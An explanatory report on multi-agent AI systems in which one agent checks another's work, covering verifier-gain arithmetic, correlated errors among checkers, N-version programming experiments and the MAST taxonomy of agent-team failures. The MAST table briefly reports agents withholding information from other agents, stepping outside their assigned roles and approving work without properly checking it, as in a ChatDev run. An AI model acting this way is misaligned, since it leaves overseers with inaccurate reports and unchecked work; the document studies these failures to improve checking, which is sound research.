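# How AI Agents Check Each Other's Work, and Why Models Miss Their Own Errors

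## How AI agents check one another's work

An AI agent is a language model with a task, a record of what has happened so far, and tools it can use, such as a web search or a terminal that runs code. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that exchange messages or files to complete one task. Many of these systems check an agent's work before passing it to the user or another agent, and send it back if it fails. The checker is often a second agent, which often runs on the same language model as the first. In *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ranks the pairing of one agent that produces work and another that judges it "among the most deployed" designs.

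In this report, the author is the agent that produced an output, and the checker is the agent or model that judges it. Research papers also use "generator" or "solver" for the author, and "verifier", "reviewer", "judge" or "monitor" for the checker.

### Agents, teams and orchestrators

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the record so far and picks an action, usually a call to a tool. The tool returns a result, the surrounding software adds both to the record, and the model reads the longer record and picks again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn of the loop as

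aₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

where h is the history, a the action, o the observation that comes back from the environment E, π the model's rule for choosing, and ⊕ means "append". The history begins with the task itself. At any step the model has two things to go on: what training left in its weights (the numbers that encode everything it has learned) and what the history contains. The full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and results, is the transcript.

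A multi-agent system runs more than one of these loops. Kim and colleagues count a model that rereads and criticises its own draft inside one loop as a single agent. Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that hands out subtasks and collects the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one, a lead agent that plans a search, starts several subagents that search in parallel, reads what they return, and decides whether to send out more.

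The most common reason to split work this way is that a model can read only so much text at once, and its answers tend to get worse as irrelevant text piles up. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. If the whole order history goes into its record, the agent has to diagnose the fault amid thousands of words of shipping details. A subagent can look up the order and return two lines instead. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for its coding agent, makes the same argument about test logs and error messages. Splitting also lets agents work at the same time, each with its own tools and instructions. Subagents are now common in coding tools, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) listed seven that support them.

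Teams of agents use several times as much computation as one agent would, and every handoff loses information. An orchestrator that receives a two-line summary from a subagent cannot see what the subagent left out.

### A missed refund

Suppose a shop asks a team of agents to forecast how much stock to buy. The orchestrator tells one agent to write a function, `monthly_sales`, that reads the table of orders and returns the net sales for a month. The table stores each refund as its own row, with a positive amount and the word "refund" in a separate column. The author agent assumes that refunds have negative amounts, so it adds up the whole amount column, expecting this to subtract them. In March the shop sold €100,000 of goods and refunded €8,000. Net sales were €92,000, but the function returns €108,000.

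A checker agent reads the code, runs it on a few orders that happen to include no refunds, gets the right total, and approves it. The orchestrator records that `monthly_sales` works, and a third agent builds the stock forecast on it. That agent does its own arithmetic correctly and has no particular reason to inspect a function that has already passed review.

The error is now harder to find than it was at the start. If another checker compares the forecast with the output of `monthly_sales`, the two will match, even though that output is wrong. Any later work that uses the same output will look consistent too. The function could have been fixed by changing one line, but fixing the forecast means working out which of several approved components is at fault, and by then the shop may have bought the stock.

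Engineers who build these systems try to keep early mistakes from spreading. In March 2026, Anthropic described a three-agent setup for writing whole applications. It told the planning agent to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in the plan would carry through to everything that followed.

### Where a check can sit

The simplest check is for the author to reread its own draft. Someone adds an instruction such as "review your work before finishing", and the same model continues in the same conversation. In the shop's case, the author would reread its function with its assumption about negative refunds still a few paragraphs above.

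A second agent can review the draft instead. Usually, the author submits its work, and the checker compares it with a list of criteria and either passes it or returns it with reasons. The author revises and resubmits until the work passes or reaches a limit on attempts. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this the evaluator-optimizer workflow. Some checkers only read the work, but the one in Anthropic's application-building setup operated the finished program through a web browser, clicking buttons as a user would. The checker's criteria matter as much as its access to the work. Anthropic warns that a checker told only to see whether the output is good will approve whatever it gets, and that checkers often run one or two tests, see them pass and stop there, as the shop's checker did.

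Agents can also vote. A system can give several agents the same task and keep the most common answer, or give several reviewers the same draft and reject it if enough of them object. In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes Council, a related feature of Microsoft's Researcher product. In Council, models from two companies each write a complete report, and another model sets out where the reports agree and differ.

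Voting helps when agents make different mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake they share. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three attempts to find a company's annual revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, one takes 120 million from the final report, and all three give the currency as dollars instead of euros. A majority vote picks the wrong number and leaves the currency error in place, because all three attempts agree on dollars.

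An orchestrator can inspect results as they come in, which makes it a natural checkpoint when agents communicate only through it. Kim and colleagues call such a team "centralized". In their "decentralized" teams, agents talk directly to each other, and "hybrid" teams do both. In their "independent" layout, a final step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them, so a system can have many agents and no check on their work. An orchestrator can also be a weak checkpoint if it reads only a summary, because a summary like "Function written and tested" wouldn't reveal the refund problem.

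Finally, an ordinary program can do the checking. A test runs the function on fixed inputs and compares the answer with a fixed expected value. It gives the same result on the same code every time, and the author's arguments for the code can't affect it. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) advises using tools like this in place of a model whenever they exist. But someone has to choose the inputs, and if the author agent also writes the tests, it may well invent sample data in which refunds are negative. The function then passes every test, because the tests contain the same error as the code.

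Real systems combine these methods. For example, a checker agent may run a test program and report to an orchestrator. This is one reason an outsider learns very little from the statement "we added a verification step."

### Right, wrong, passed, rejected

Whatever does the checking, an output that is either right or wrong meets a checker that either passes or rejects it. Take an invented batch of 100 functions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

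| | Checker passes it | Checker rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | True acceptance: 76 | False rejection: 4 |
| Output is wrong | False acceptance: 12 | True rejection: 8 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker passes, here 76 out of 80 (95%). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it passes, here 12 out of 20 (60%), including the refund function.

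The false acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the share of approved work that is wrong. A rate of 60% means that the checker approved 60% of the wrong functions. Of the 88 functions it approved, 12 are wrong, or about one in seven. That share depends heavily on how good the author was. The verifier gain, which is the share of accepted outputs that are right minus the share of all outputs that are right, also depends on the author.

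Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a checker catches errors. The checker gave the correct verdict in 84 of 100 cases, but approving everything without looking would have been correct in 80. When most work is right, a checker can be right most of the time and still miss most of the errors.

False rejections also cause problems, because they force another round of revision in which the author may break code that was fine. *Outcomes*, a guide to Anthropic's grading feature (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), regards the two mistakes as unequal, since a grader that is too strict causes an extra loop, while one that is too lenient ends the loop with the bad version in place. A designer can shift the balance between them. If three reviewers look at each function and one objection is enough to reject it, fewer errors get through than under a majority rule, but more good work is rejected.

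To fill in the table, someone needs a way to tell which outputs are right without relying on the checker. A correct set of accounts would work for `monthly_sales`, but there may be no equivalent for the design of a web page.

### What "the same model" can mean

In a self-check, the same model does the work and checks it. The author and the checker can share weights, a conversation, instructions or information, and each kind of sharing could let the refund error through for a different reason.

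A checker that shares weights with the model it checks has had the same training. If training taught the model to expect refunds to be negative, a new copy will expect this too, however carefully it reads. Copies can give different answers because a model picks its words with some randomness, but they tend toward the same ones. Researchers call errors correlated when two models make them on the same items more often than their separate error rates would predict. The checker can also be more or less closely related to the model it checks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes self-verification, checks by another model in the same family, and checks by a model from a different family.

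A checker that shares a conversation with the author can see the author's whole history, which *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes as including the instructions, the intermediate reasoning and the trade-offs made along the way. The shop's transcript includes a statement that refunds are negative, and a model rereading the code in that conversation reads that statement too. The remedy is a fresh session, a new conversation in which the checker cannot see how the author arrived at the output. Some of the reasoning can still reach the checker through the output itself, for example if the author left a comment in the code that refunds are negative. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, treats repeated review as a further issue, since a checker on its second pass may see its own earlier verdict.

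Instructions are what the system tells each agent to do. The author was asked for net monthly sales, but its brief didn't mention refunds. If the checker is given the same brief and asked to confirm that the work meets it, its review will have the same gap. A checker told to test a month that includes refunds would probably find the error, even if it had the same weights as the author. Song also treats the checker's standing as a separate factor, meaning whether its role places it beneath the author and so encourages it to defer.

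A check also depends on what information the checker has. In the example, neither the author nor the checker looked at how the table stores a refund. Even a different company's model, in a fresh session with excellent instructions, could not settle the matter from the code alone, but one look at a refund row would. Zhang and colleagues make this argument against voting and against judges that only read, because both rely on the model's prior beliefs when the files could supply evidence.

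Hiding the author's reasoning can keep the checker from being misled, and giving it access to the data can help it catch mistakes. People describe both as making a check more independent, though the first removes information and the second adds it. Hiding too much also weakens the check, because a checker that sees the code without the original request cannot tell whether the shop wanted refunds subtracted.

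Some common arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Weights | Conversation | Instructions | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author rereads its draft | Same | Same | Original task, plus a request to review | Same |
| Fresh session, output only | Same | New | Review only | No request, no reasoning |
| Fresh session, output and request | Same | New | Review, against the request | No reasoning |
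| Grader described by Nowicki and Bhat | Same | New | Detailed scoring guide | No reasoning, but can open the cited sources |
| Different model, output and request | Different | New | Review, against the request | No reasoning |

Moving from one row to another often changes several columns at once. If the author misses the refund error on rereading and a fresh session with only the code catches it, the reason may be the new conversation, the narrower instructions, or the missing request. Song acknowledges this problem in comparing those two arrangements. A different model may also catch the refund error simply because it is more capable, and a stronger version of the original model might have caught it too.

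## Theory: how much a check can add

Some limits on checking follow from arithmetic, whatever models do the work.

### Verifier gain

Suppose the author gets a share p of its outputs right, and the checker has a true acceptance rate t and a false acceptance rate f. Right answers that pass make up pt of everything the author produces, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

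pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The verifier gain is this share minus p. Over a common denominator, the numerator becomes p(t − pt − (1 − p)f), which simplifies to p(1 − p)(t − f):

gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Here is what the formula gives for an author who is right 70% of the time and a checker that passes 90% of right answers:

| False acceptance rate f | Share of all answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right | Gain |
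|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | 91.3% | 21.3 points |
| 0.5 | 78% | 80.8% | 10.8 points |
| 0.71 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 4.7 points |
| 0.9 | 90% | 70% | 0 |

In the last row, the checker passes right and wrong answers equally often, so t − f is zero and the gain is zero for any author. This checker still rejects one answer in ten, so it may seem to be working. If f is higher than t, the gain is negative, and the system would do better without the check.

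The result is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the author's odds, p to 1 − p, multiplied by t/f. An author with p = 0.7 has odds of 7 to 3. A checker that passes right answers 1.8 times as often as wrong ones (0.9 against 0.5) raises those odds to 12.6 to 3. If the checker becomes stricter and passes half as many right answers and half as many wrong ones, the odds stay the same and the system rejects more work.

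How much a check can add depends on how often the author is right. The checker with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 adds 11 points when the author is right 70% of the time, but only 2 points at 95%. It adds 7 points at 10%, where most of what it accepts is still wrong. A later section covers the gains measured for real models.

### When checking is easier than producing

A check helps only if t is higher than f. People usually expect it to be, because checking an answer seems easier than producing one. For example, solving x³ + 2x = 1,353 takes algebra or trial and error, but checking that 11 is a solution only takes cubing 11 and adding 22. A model that can't solve the equation may still get this arithmetic right. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to chains of deductions, where the author has to find a chain from the premises to the conclusion and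 the checker only has to test whether it holds.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made this intuition measurable by defining the generation-verification gap. To calculate it, they take a model's answers, keep or favour those that a checker scores highly, and subtract the average quality before filtering from the average quality after. If answers are either right or wrong and the checker either passes or rejects them, this gap is the verifier gain, calculated separately for each question.

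The gap depended heavily on the task and the model. In one test, models solved 288 small Sudoku puzzles, sampling 128 answers per puzzle and judging every answer themselves. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, got 8.8% of its answers right, and filtering by its own judgments added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version got 2.1% right, and filtering added nothing. Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is much easier to check than to solve, but a model still has to be able to do the checking. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics, but not Sudoku.

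On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every size of Qwen-2, although the largest model answered 41% correctly. A trivia answer can't be checked by substitution. The model judges the answer using the same memory that produced it, so checking won't supply a fact the memory lacks.

A later paper, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), complicates this explanation. The researchers trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. Early on, the models could recognise facts that they could not yet state, but this gap usually closed as training continued. A model may therefore be able to check facts that it has seen only a few times and cannot yet recall. However, the researchers supplied the wrong answers in these tests. A model probably has more trouble rejecting its own wrong answers,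 because it already found them plausible. The two results are compatible if the gap for facts exists mainly for mistakes the model did not make itself.

Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the facts partway through training. The models switched to giving the new answers, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new and the old ones. A checker in this state would accept an outdated answer even though it would no longer give that answer itself.

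The gap can also vanish in ordinary work, as when a checker only reads the refund function from the previous section. If the checker had the correct total for a month with refunds, it would only have to run the function and compare two numbers.

Work from more capable models is also harder to check. When Song and colleagues kept the checker fixed and gave it such work, the gap shrank because the remaining errors were harder to detect. The gap also shrank when they repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, without adding new information. Within two or three rounds, it was close to zero.

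### Trying again until something passes

Verifier gain describes the answers that pass the check, but a system also needs a way to handle those that fail. The simplest is resampling, where the author keeps producing new answers until the checker accepts one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* defines verifier gain as the improvement that unlimited resampling would bring. Its experiments paired 12 models with one another in every combination and allowed up to ten attempts per problem. The formula predicted the real improvement better at ten attempts than at three, as expected, since ten is closer to unlimited resampling.

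*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the formula for a limited number of attempts. Write a for pt, the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s for pt + (1 − p)f, the chance that it passes at all. The chance of ending up with a right answer within N attempts is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

With p = 0.7, t = 0.9 and f = 0.5, this comes to 63% after one attempt, 77% after two and 80% after three. It never exceeds 80.8%, the figure in the table above. Further attempts make it nearly certain that some answer will pass, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

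The true ceiling is often lower, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose the author always answers the easy half of the questions correctly and answers the hard half correctly 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 70%. The easy half has no room for improvement, and resampling can raise accuracy on the hard half to at most 54.5%, so the overall ceiling is about 77%.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this ceiling in programming tasks. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on the HumanEval+ benchmark. The checker was the smaller set of tests from the original benchmark, and a much larger hidden set showed which accepted programs were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution rounded fractions to whole numbers, and it passed because the original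 tests contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models produced more of these false passes. Even with unlimited attempts, some of them would have been less accurate than a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was on a single try. The conditions were fairly favorable, since humans had written the tests and the tests never rejected a correct program. The models are old now, but the limit on accuracy applies to any checker that sometimes passes wrong answers.

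Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost a set number of points, and giving up scored zero. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. Easy tasks pass within a few tries, so most of the remaining tasks are hard, and a program that finally passes one is more likely to be wrong. Beyond the best number of attempts, scores fell much more slowly for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

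If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, accepting an answer is worthwhile on average only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). For c = 4, this threshold is 80%. In the table above, the checker with f = 0.5 is just above this threshold, at 80.8%. The checker with f = 0.71 is below it, so a system using that checker would do better to deliver no answers.

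A program that checks formal proofs is the main exception. It never accepts an invalid proof, so f is zero, and the author can keep trying as long as the budget lasts. Someone still has to check that the proven theorem is the one they wanted.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

If one checker accepts too many wrong outputs, one response is to add a second and reject any output that either checker rejects. An error then gets through only if both checkers miss it. Let m be each checker's false acceptance rate, the probability that it misses an error.

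Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The score has mean m and variance m(1 − m). The covariance of two checkers' scores is the probability that both miss, minus m². The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance, so

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each checker misses 30% of errors (m = 0.3), the probability that both miss a given error is 0.09 when they err independently (ρ = 0) and 0.216 when ρ = 0.6. In the second case, the second checker misses 72% of the errors that the first one missed.

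Correlation between checkers' verdicts reduces the gain from adding a second checker. Suppose an author is right with probability p = 0.7, and a checker accepts right answers with probability t = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability f = 0.3. Of the answers the checker accepts, 87.5% are right. If a second, independent checker with the same rates must also accept, this rises to 95.5%. If the two checkers' verdicts have a correlation of 0.6, on both right and wrong answers, it rises to only 90.3%, although the second checker costs the same to run.

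For this formula, ρ must be computed only on wrong outputs. Two accurate checkers will agree on most of a mixed batch because both are usually right, but this agreement doesn't show whether they miss the same errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes this problem for repeated judgments by a single model. The correlation computed on the whole batch looked much higher for two of the models than for the rest, but the difference disappeared once the calculation treated right and wrong answers separately.

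For a larger panel, there is a common shorthand called the effective number of checkers. If N checkers each have an error variance of m(1 − m), and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

m(1 − m) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

A panel of n independent checkers would have a variance of m(1 − m)/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With an error correlation of ρ = 0.6, two checkers are worth 1.25 independent ones, and nine are worth 1.55. A panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent checkers, here 1.67, and *RoPoLL* (2026) uses this limit to justify stopping at three judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) takes the formula from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from ten people in one household than from ten strangers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model judges with an average correlation of 0.36 is worth about 2.6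 independent ones.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the effective number describes only the average of the checkers' errors. A majority vote can behave quite differently, because correlations between pairs do not determine how often a group of three will be wrong. For example, suppose there are three checkers and four equally likely cases. In one case nobody errs, and in each of the other three a different pair errs. Each checker is wrong half the time and every pair has a correlation of zero, so the formula gives an effective number of three. But the majority is wrong in three cases out of four, which is worse than a single checker.

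### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Engineers used pairs of programs to control the flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals in Sweden. Supporters of the method assumed that versions written independently would also fail independently.

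Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this doesn't follow. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Pick two programmers at random, and the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is what independence would predict. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Two programs written by people who have never met can therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are hard for everyone. The paper illustrates this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the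 time instead of 25%.

This also explains where ρ can come from in the formula for two checkers, since Var(θ) takes the place of ρm(1 − m). Suppose a quarter of the errors are hard, so that 90% of possible checkers would miss each one, and the rest are easy, so that only 10% would. The average miss rate is 30%. Two checkers picked at random will both miss an error 21% of the time, instead of the 9% expected if their misses were independent, even though neither has seen the other's work. A fresh session stops one checker from influencing another, but it doesn't help with errors that are hard for both.

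In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. A majority vote needs 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures gives five. If more than half of all programs would fail on an input, adding versions makes the vote on that input less reliable, because a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority.

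The following year, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

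Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles rather than the angles, which works in pure mathematics but can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student forgot one of the two ways this can happen.

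Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or ordinary testing may catch the one-off mistakes and leave the shared ones. If the second explanation is right, an AI checker that comes after a round of tests would face the errors that checkers are most likely to share. The experiment covered one small program, written mostly by students with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming fails. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that using several versions increases reliability, but no agreement on how much.

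Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools and asked for the program in three languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs drew the circle that passes through three points, where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages with different tools often failed on the same inputs.

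Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 tests, and the average group of three failed 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Any two sound programs could always outvote it. More than half of the programs never failed, so most groups of three included at least two such programs. The worst groups failed 419 times because two of their three members shared an error.

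### Checking the parts and checking the whole

So far, each check has covered a complete piece of work. In a larger team, each checker may see only one part, or only the place where two parts meet. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes two ways such a team can fail even if every agent reasons perfectly.

In the first case, the information needed to settle the matter is missing. For example, two shops might send the same request and receive the same code, but one stores refunds as positive amounts and the other as negative, so the code is right for only one of them. A checker that sees only the request and the code has to give the same verdict for both shops, so it will be wrong about one. More checkers, longer reasoning or a discussion won't help, since agents that only talk to each other can't learn anything that none of them has seen. (A later section covers a related theorem about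 debate.) If k situations look the same and each needs a different action, no strategy can guarantee success more than 1/k of the time.

In the second, the agents have all the information between them, but the parts do not fit together. Heng's example uses three abstract variables, but it works equally well with prices. One reviewer requires the price on the website to equal the price in the contract. A second requires the contract price to equal the invoice price. A third requires the invoice price to differ from the website price, because only one of them should include tax. Any two of these rules are easy to satisfy together, but all three are impossible because the first two force the website and invoice prices to be equal.

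According to a theorem from database research, if the overlaps between the agents' parts form a tree, with no loops, then parts that agree in pairs always fit together as a whole. If the overlaps contain a loop, some sets of rules will agree in pairs and still contradict one another. The overlaps form a tree when a planner hands over to a coder, who hands over to a tester, or when every agent deals only with an orchestrator that holds all the shared information. They form a loop when three teams each share an interface with the other two. When there is a loop, the work may still be consistent, but checks on pairs can't guarantee it. Checking groups of three or four can't guarantee it either, because whatever the group size, a longer loop can contain a contradiction that these checks miss.

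The theorem assumes that agents compare what each considers possible, such as plans, rules and ranges. If the three reviewers had written down actual prices and compared those, they would have found the contradiction. The theorem also assumes that every comparison is exact, so even on a tree, the guarantee fails if a checker misses half of all mismatches. Finally, it assumes that for each rule, some agent sees everything the rule covers. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10, and nobody has spent anything yet. Each correctly finds that it can spend 6, but together they spend 12. Heng proposes giving the budget an owner that checks the running total before approving each purchase, or splitting it into a fixed quota for each agent.

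## Transcript studies: where teams of agents fail

The formulas in the previous section require known error rates, but nobody knows those rates for a working team. A team may also skip checking its work, or ignore what a check finds. Several research groups have looked for these problems by reading transcripts and marking what went wrong.

### Building MAST

Later studies usually start from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. Six experts read 150 transcripts of agent teams. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which readers start without a list of categories, describe each problem in free notes, and compare the notes across cases until they find no new kinds of problem in new transcripts. The experts then labelled transcripts independently, compared their labels, and rewrote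 the definitions that had caused disagreements.

By the end, their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters because most types of failure are absent from most transcripts, so two annotators who hardly marked anything would still agree nearly all the time. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but it describes people who had settled the definitions together. Newcomers might agree less.

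Cemri and colleagues then collected 1,642 transcripts from seven systems and used OpenAI's o1 model to assign most of the labels. The resulting dataset, MAST-Data, covers programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

The number of types is partly a matter of choice. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 types in four groups, based on the work of four annotators. The current version has 14 in three groups:

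| Group | Type of failure | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a requirement or constraint of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent steps outside its role, for example by taking a decision that belongs to another agent | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo steps that they have already finished | 15.7% |
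| | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out of the record, and an agent carries on from an earlier point | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when they should stop, and may carry on for no reason | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.35%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again without good reason and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information instead of asking | 6.8% |
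| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from its goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent has information that would change another agent's decision, but doesn't pass it on | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it or recommended | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch between reasoning and action | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes a different one | 13.2% |
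| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The team stops before it has met its goal or exchanged the information it needs | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | The team checks only part of the result, or none of it | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | The team checks the result but fails to validate it properly | 9.1% |

### What the percentages count

The shares add up to about 100% because they are shares of all the failure labels in the dataset. One run can have several labels. Each label is either present or absent for a run, so the share of runs with a given type of failure equals its share of labels multiplied by the average number of labels per run. If runs averaged three labels, for example, incorrect verification would appear in 27% of runs, although it makes up 9.1% of labels.

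The 9.1% isn't a false acceptance rate either, because it leaves out the errors that checkers caught. The shares also depend on the mix of systems and tasks in the dataset, so they could be quite different for another collection of agent teams.

Articles about agents often state that 79% of multi-agent failures come from specification and coordination. This number comes from an earlier version of the MAST paper, which attributed 41.77% of failures to specification, 36.94% to misalignment between agents, and 21.30% to verification. The first two add up to 78.7%. In the current version, Cemri and colleagues call the specification group "system design issues", and the corresponding total is about 77%.

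Some publications still use the old shares. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) used them more than a year after the first version of MAST came out. SoftwareSeni's *Why Forty Percent of Multi-Agent AI Projects Fail*, a vendor's article, combines the 79% with ranges from the current version, and contrasts specification and coordination with "technical implementation". MAST doesn't support that contrast, because it counts some technical problems, such as an agent losing part of its conversation history, under system design.

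### When the check fails

The verification group covers several ways a check can fail. If a team stops too early, a check planned for a later stage never happens. If it checks only part of the work, errors in the rest go through. If it checks badly, it may approve an error it looked at directly. The shop's checker from the first section failed in two of these ways, because it tried too few kinds of order and then passed a faulty function.

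In one transcript, ChatDev, a system whose agents take the roles of staff at a software company, was asked to write a chess game. An author agent wrote the program, and a checker agent confirmed that it compiled but didn't run it or check its behaviour against the rules of chess. The team delivered a program that broke those rules and accepted badly formatted input.

Compiling catches errors of form, but a chess program that lets a bishop move like a rook still compiles, so compiling gives zero verifier gain for this kind of mistake. A checker could have looked up the rules of chess online, started a game and tried an illegal move. Cemri and colleagues recommend checking at several levels, from whether the code runs to whether the product does what the user asked for, both during the work and at the end.

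They also observed that systems with dedicated checking agents, such as ChatDev and the similar MetaGPT, generally had fewer failures than systems without them, though they still failed many tasks. The systems worked on different tasks, so the checkers may not be the reason for the difference. A later section covers controlled comparisons of systems with and without checkers.

### Two changes to ChatDev

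Cemri and colleagues also tested whether reorganising ChatDev would help. They gave it requests for 32 programs, using GPT-4o as the underlying model throughout. The original version succeeded on 8 of the 32 requests (25.0%).

In some of the original runs, the chief product officer agent ended its discussion with the chief executive agent before they had dealt with all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it. They also told the checking agents to look for unusual cases specific to the task. With these changes, ChatDev succeeded on 11 of the requested programs (34.4%), a gain of 9.4 percentage points.

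The other change let work go back to an earlier stage. Originally, each stage handed its results to the next and was then finished. The new process ended only when the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, or when the loop reached a fixed limit. This version succeeded on 40.6% of the requests (13 programs), 15.6 percentage points more than the original.

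That account comes from the paper's appendix, while the main text attributes the 15.6-point improvement to an added check of the program against the overall goal. In the blog post *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), including Cemri and Pan, treat the same figure as roughly the most that prompt changes can achieve. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the result. A review loop gives the agent writing the program more attempts as well as more checks, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

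The numbers are also small. The better version completed five more programs than the original. Even if it completed every program that the original did, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A similar trial with AG2, a system whose agents discussed school mathematics problems, gave a mixed result. Giving the prompt a clearer structure and a section on verification raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a solver, a programmer and a checker raised it by a similar amount with GPT-4o, but by less than one point with GPT-4.

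### Weaknesses in the labels

o1 assigned most of the MAST labels, so the study relies on a model to judge the work of other models. Cemri and colleagues compared o1's labels with the experts' and found a kappa of 0.58 when o1 had only the definitions and 0.77 when it also had worked examples.

With the examples, o1 agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, but this includes the many cases in which neither saw a failure. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about 17% of the failures it marked were not marked by the experts. Errors of this size are unlikely to overturn the finding that all three groups are common, but they could easily change the order of types with similar rates, such as incomplete verification at 8.2% and incorrect verification at 9.1%. The results for rare types are even less certain, because o1 could agree with the experts across all 14 types overall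 and still be wrong about a type that hardly ever occurs.

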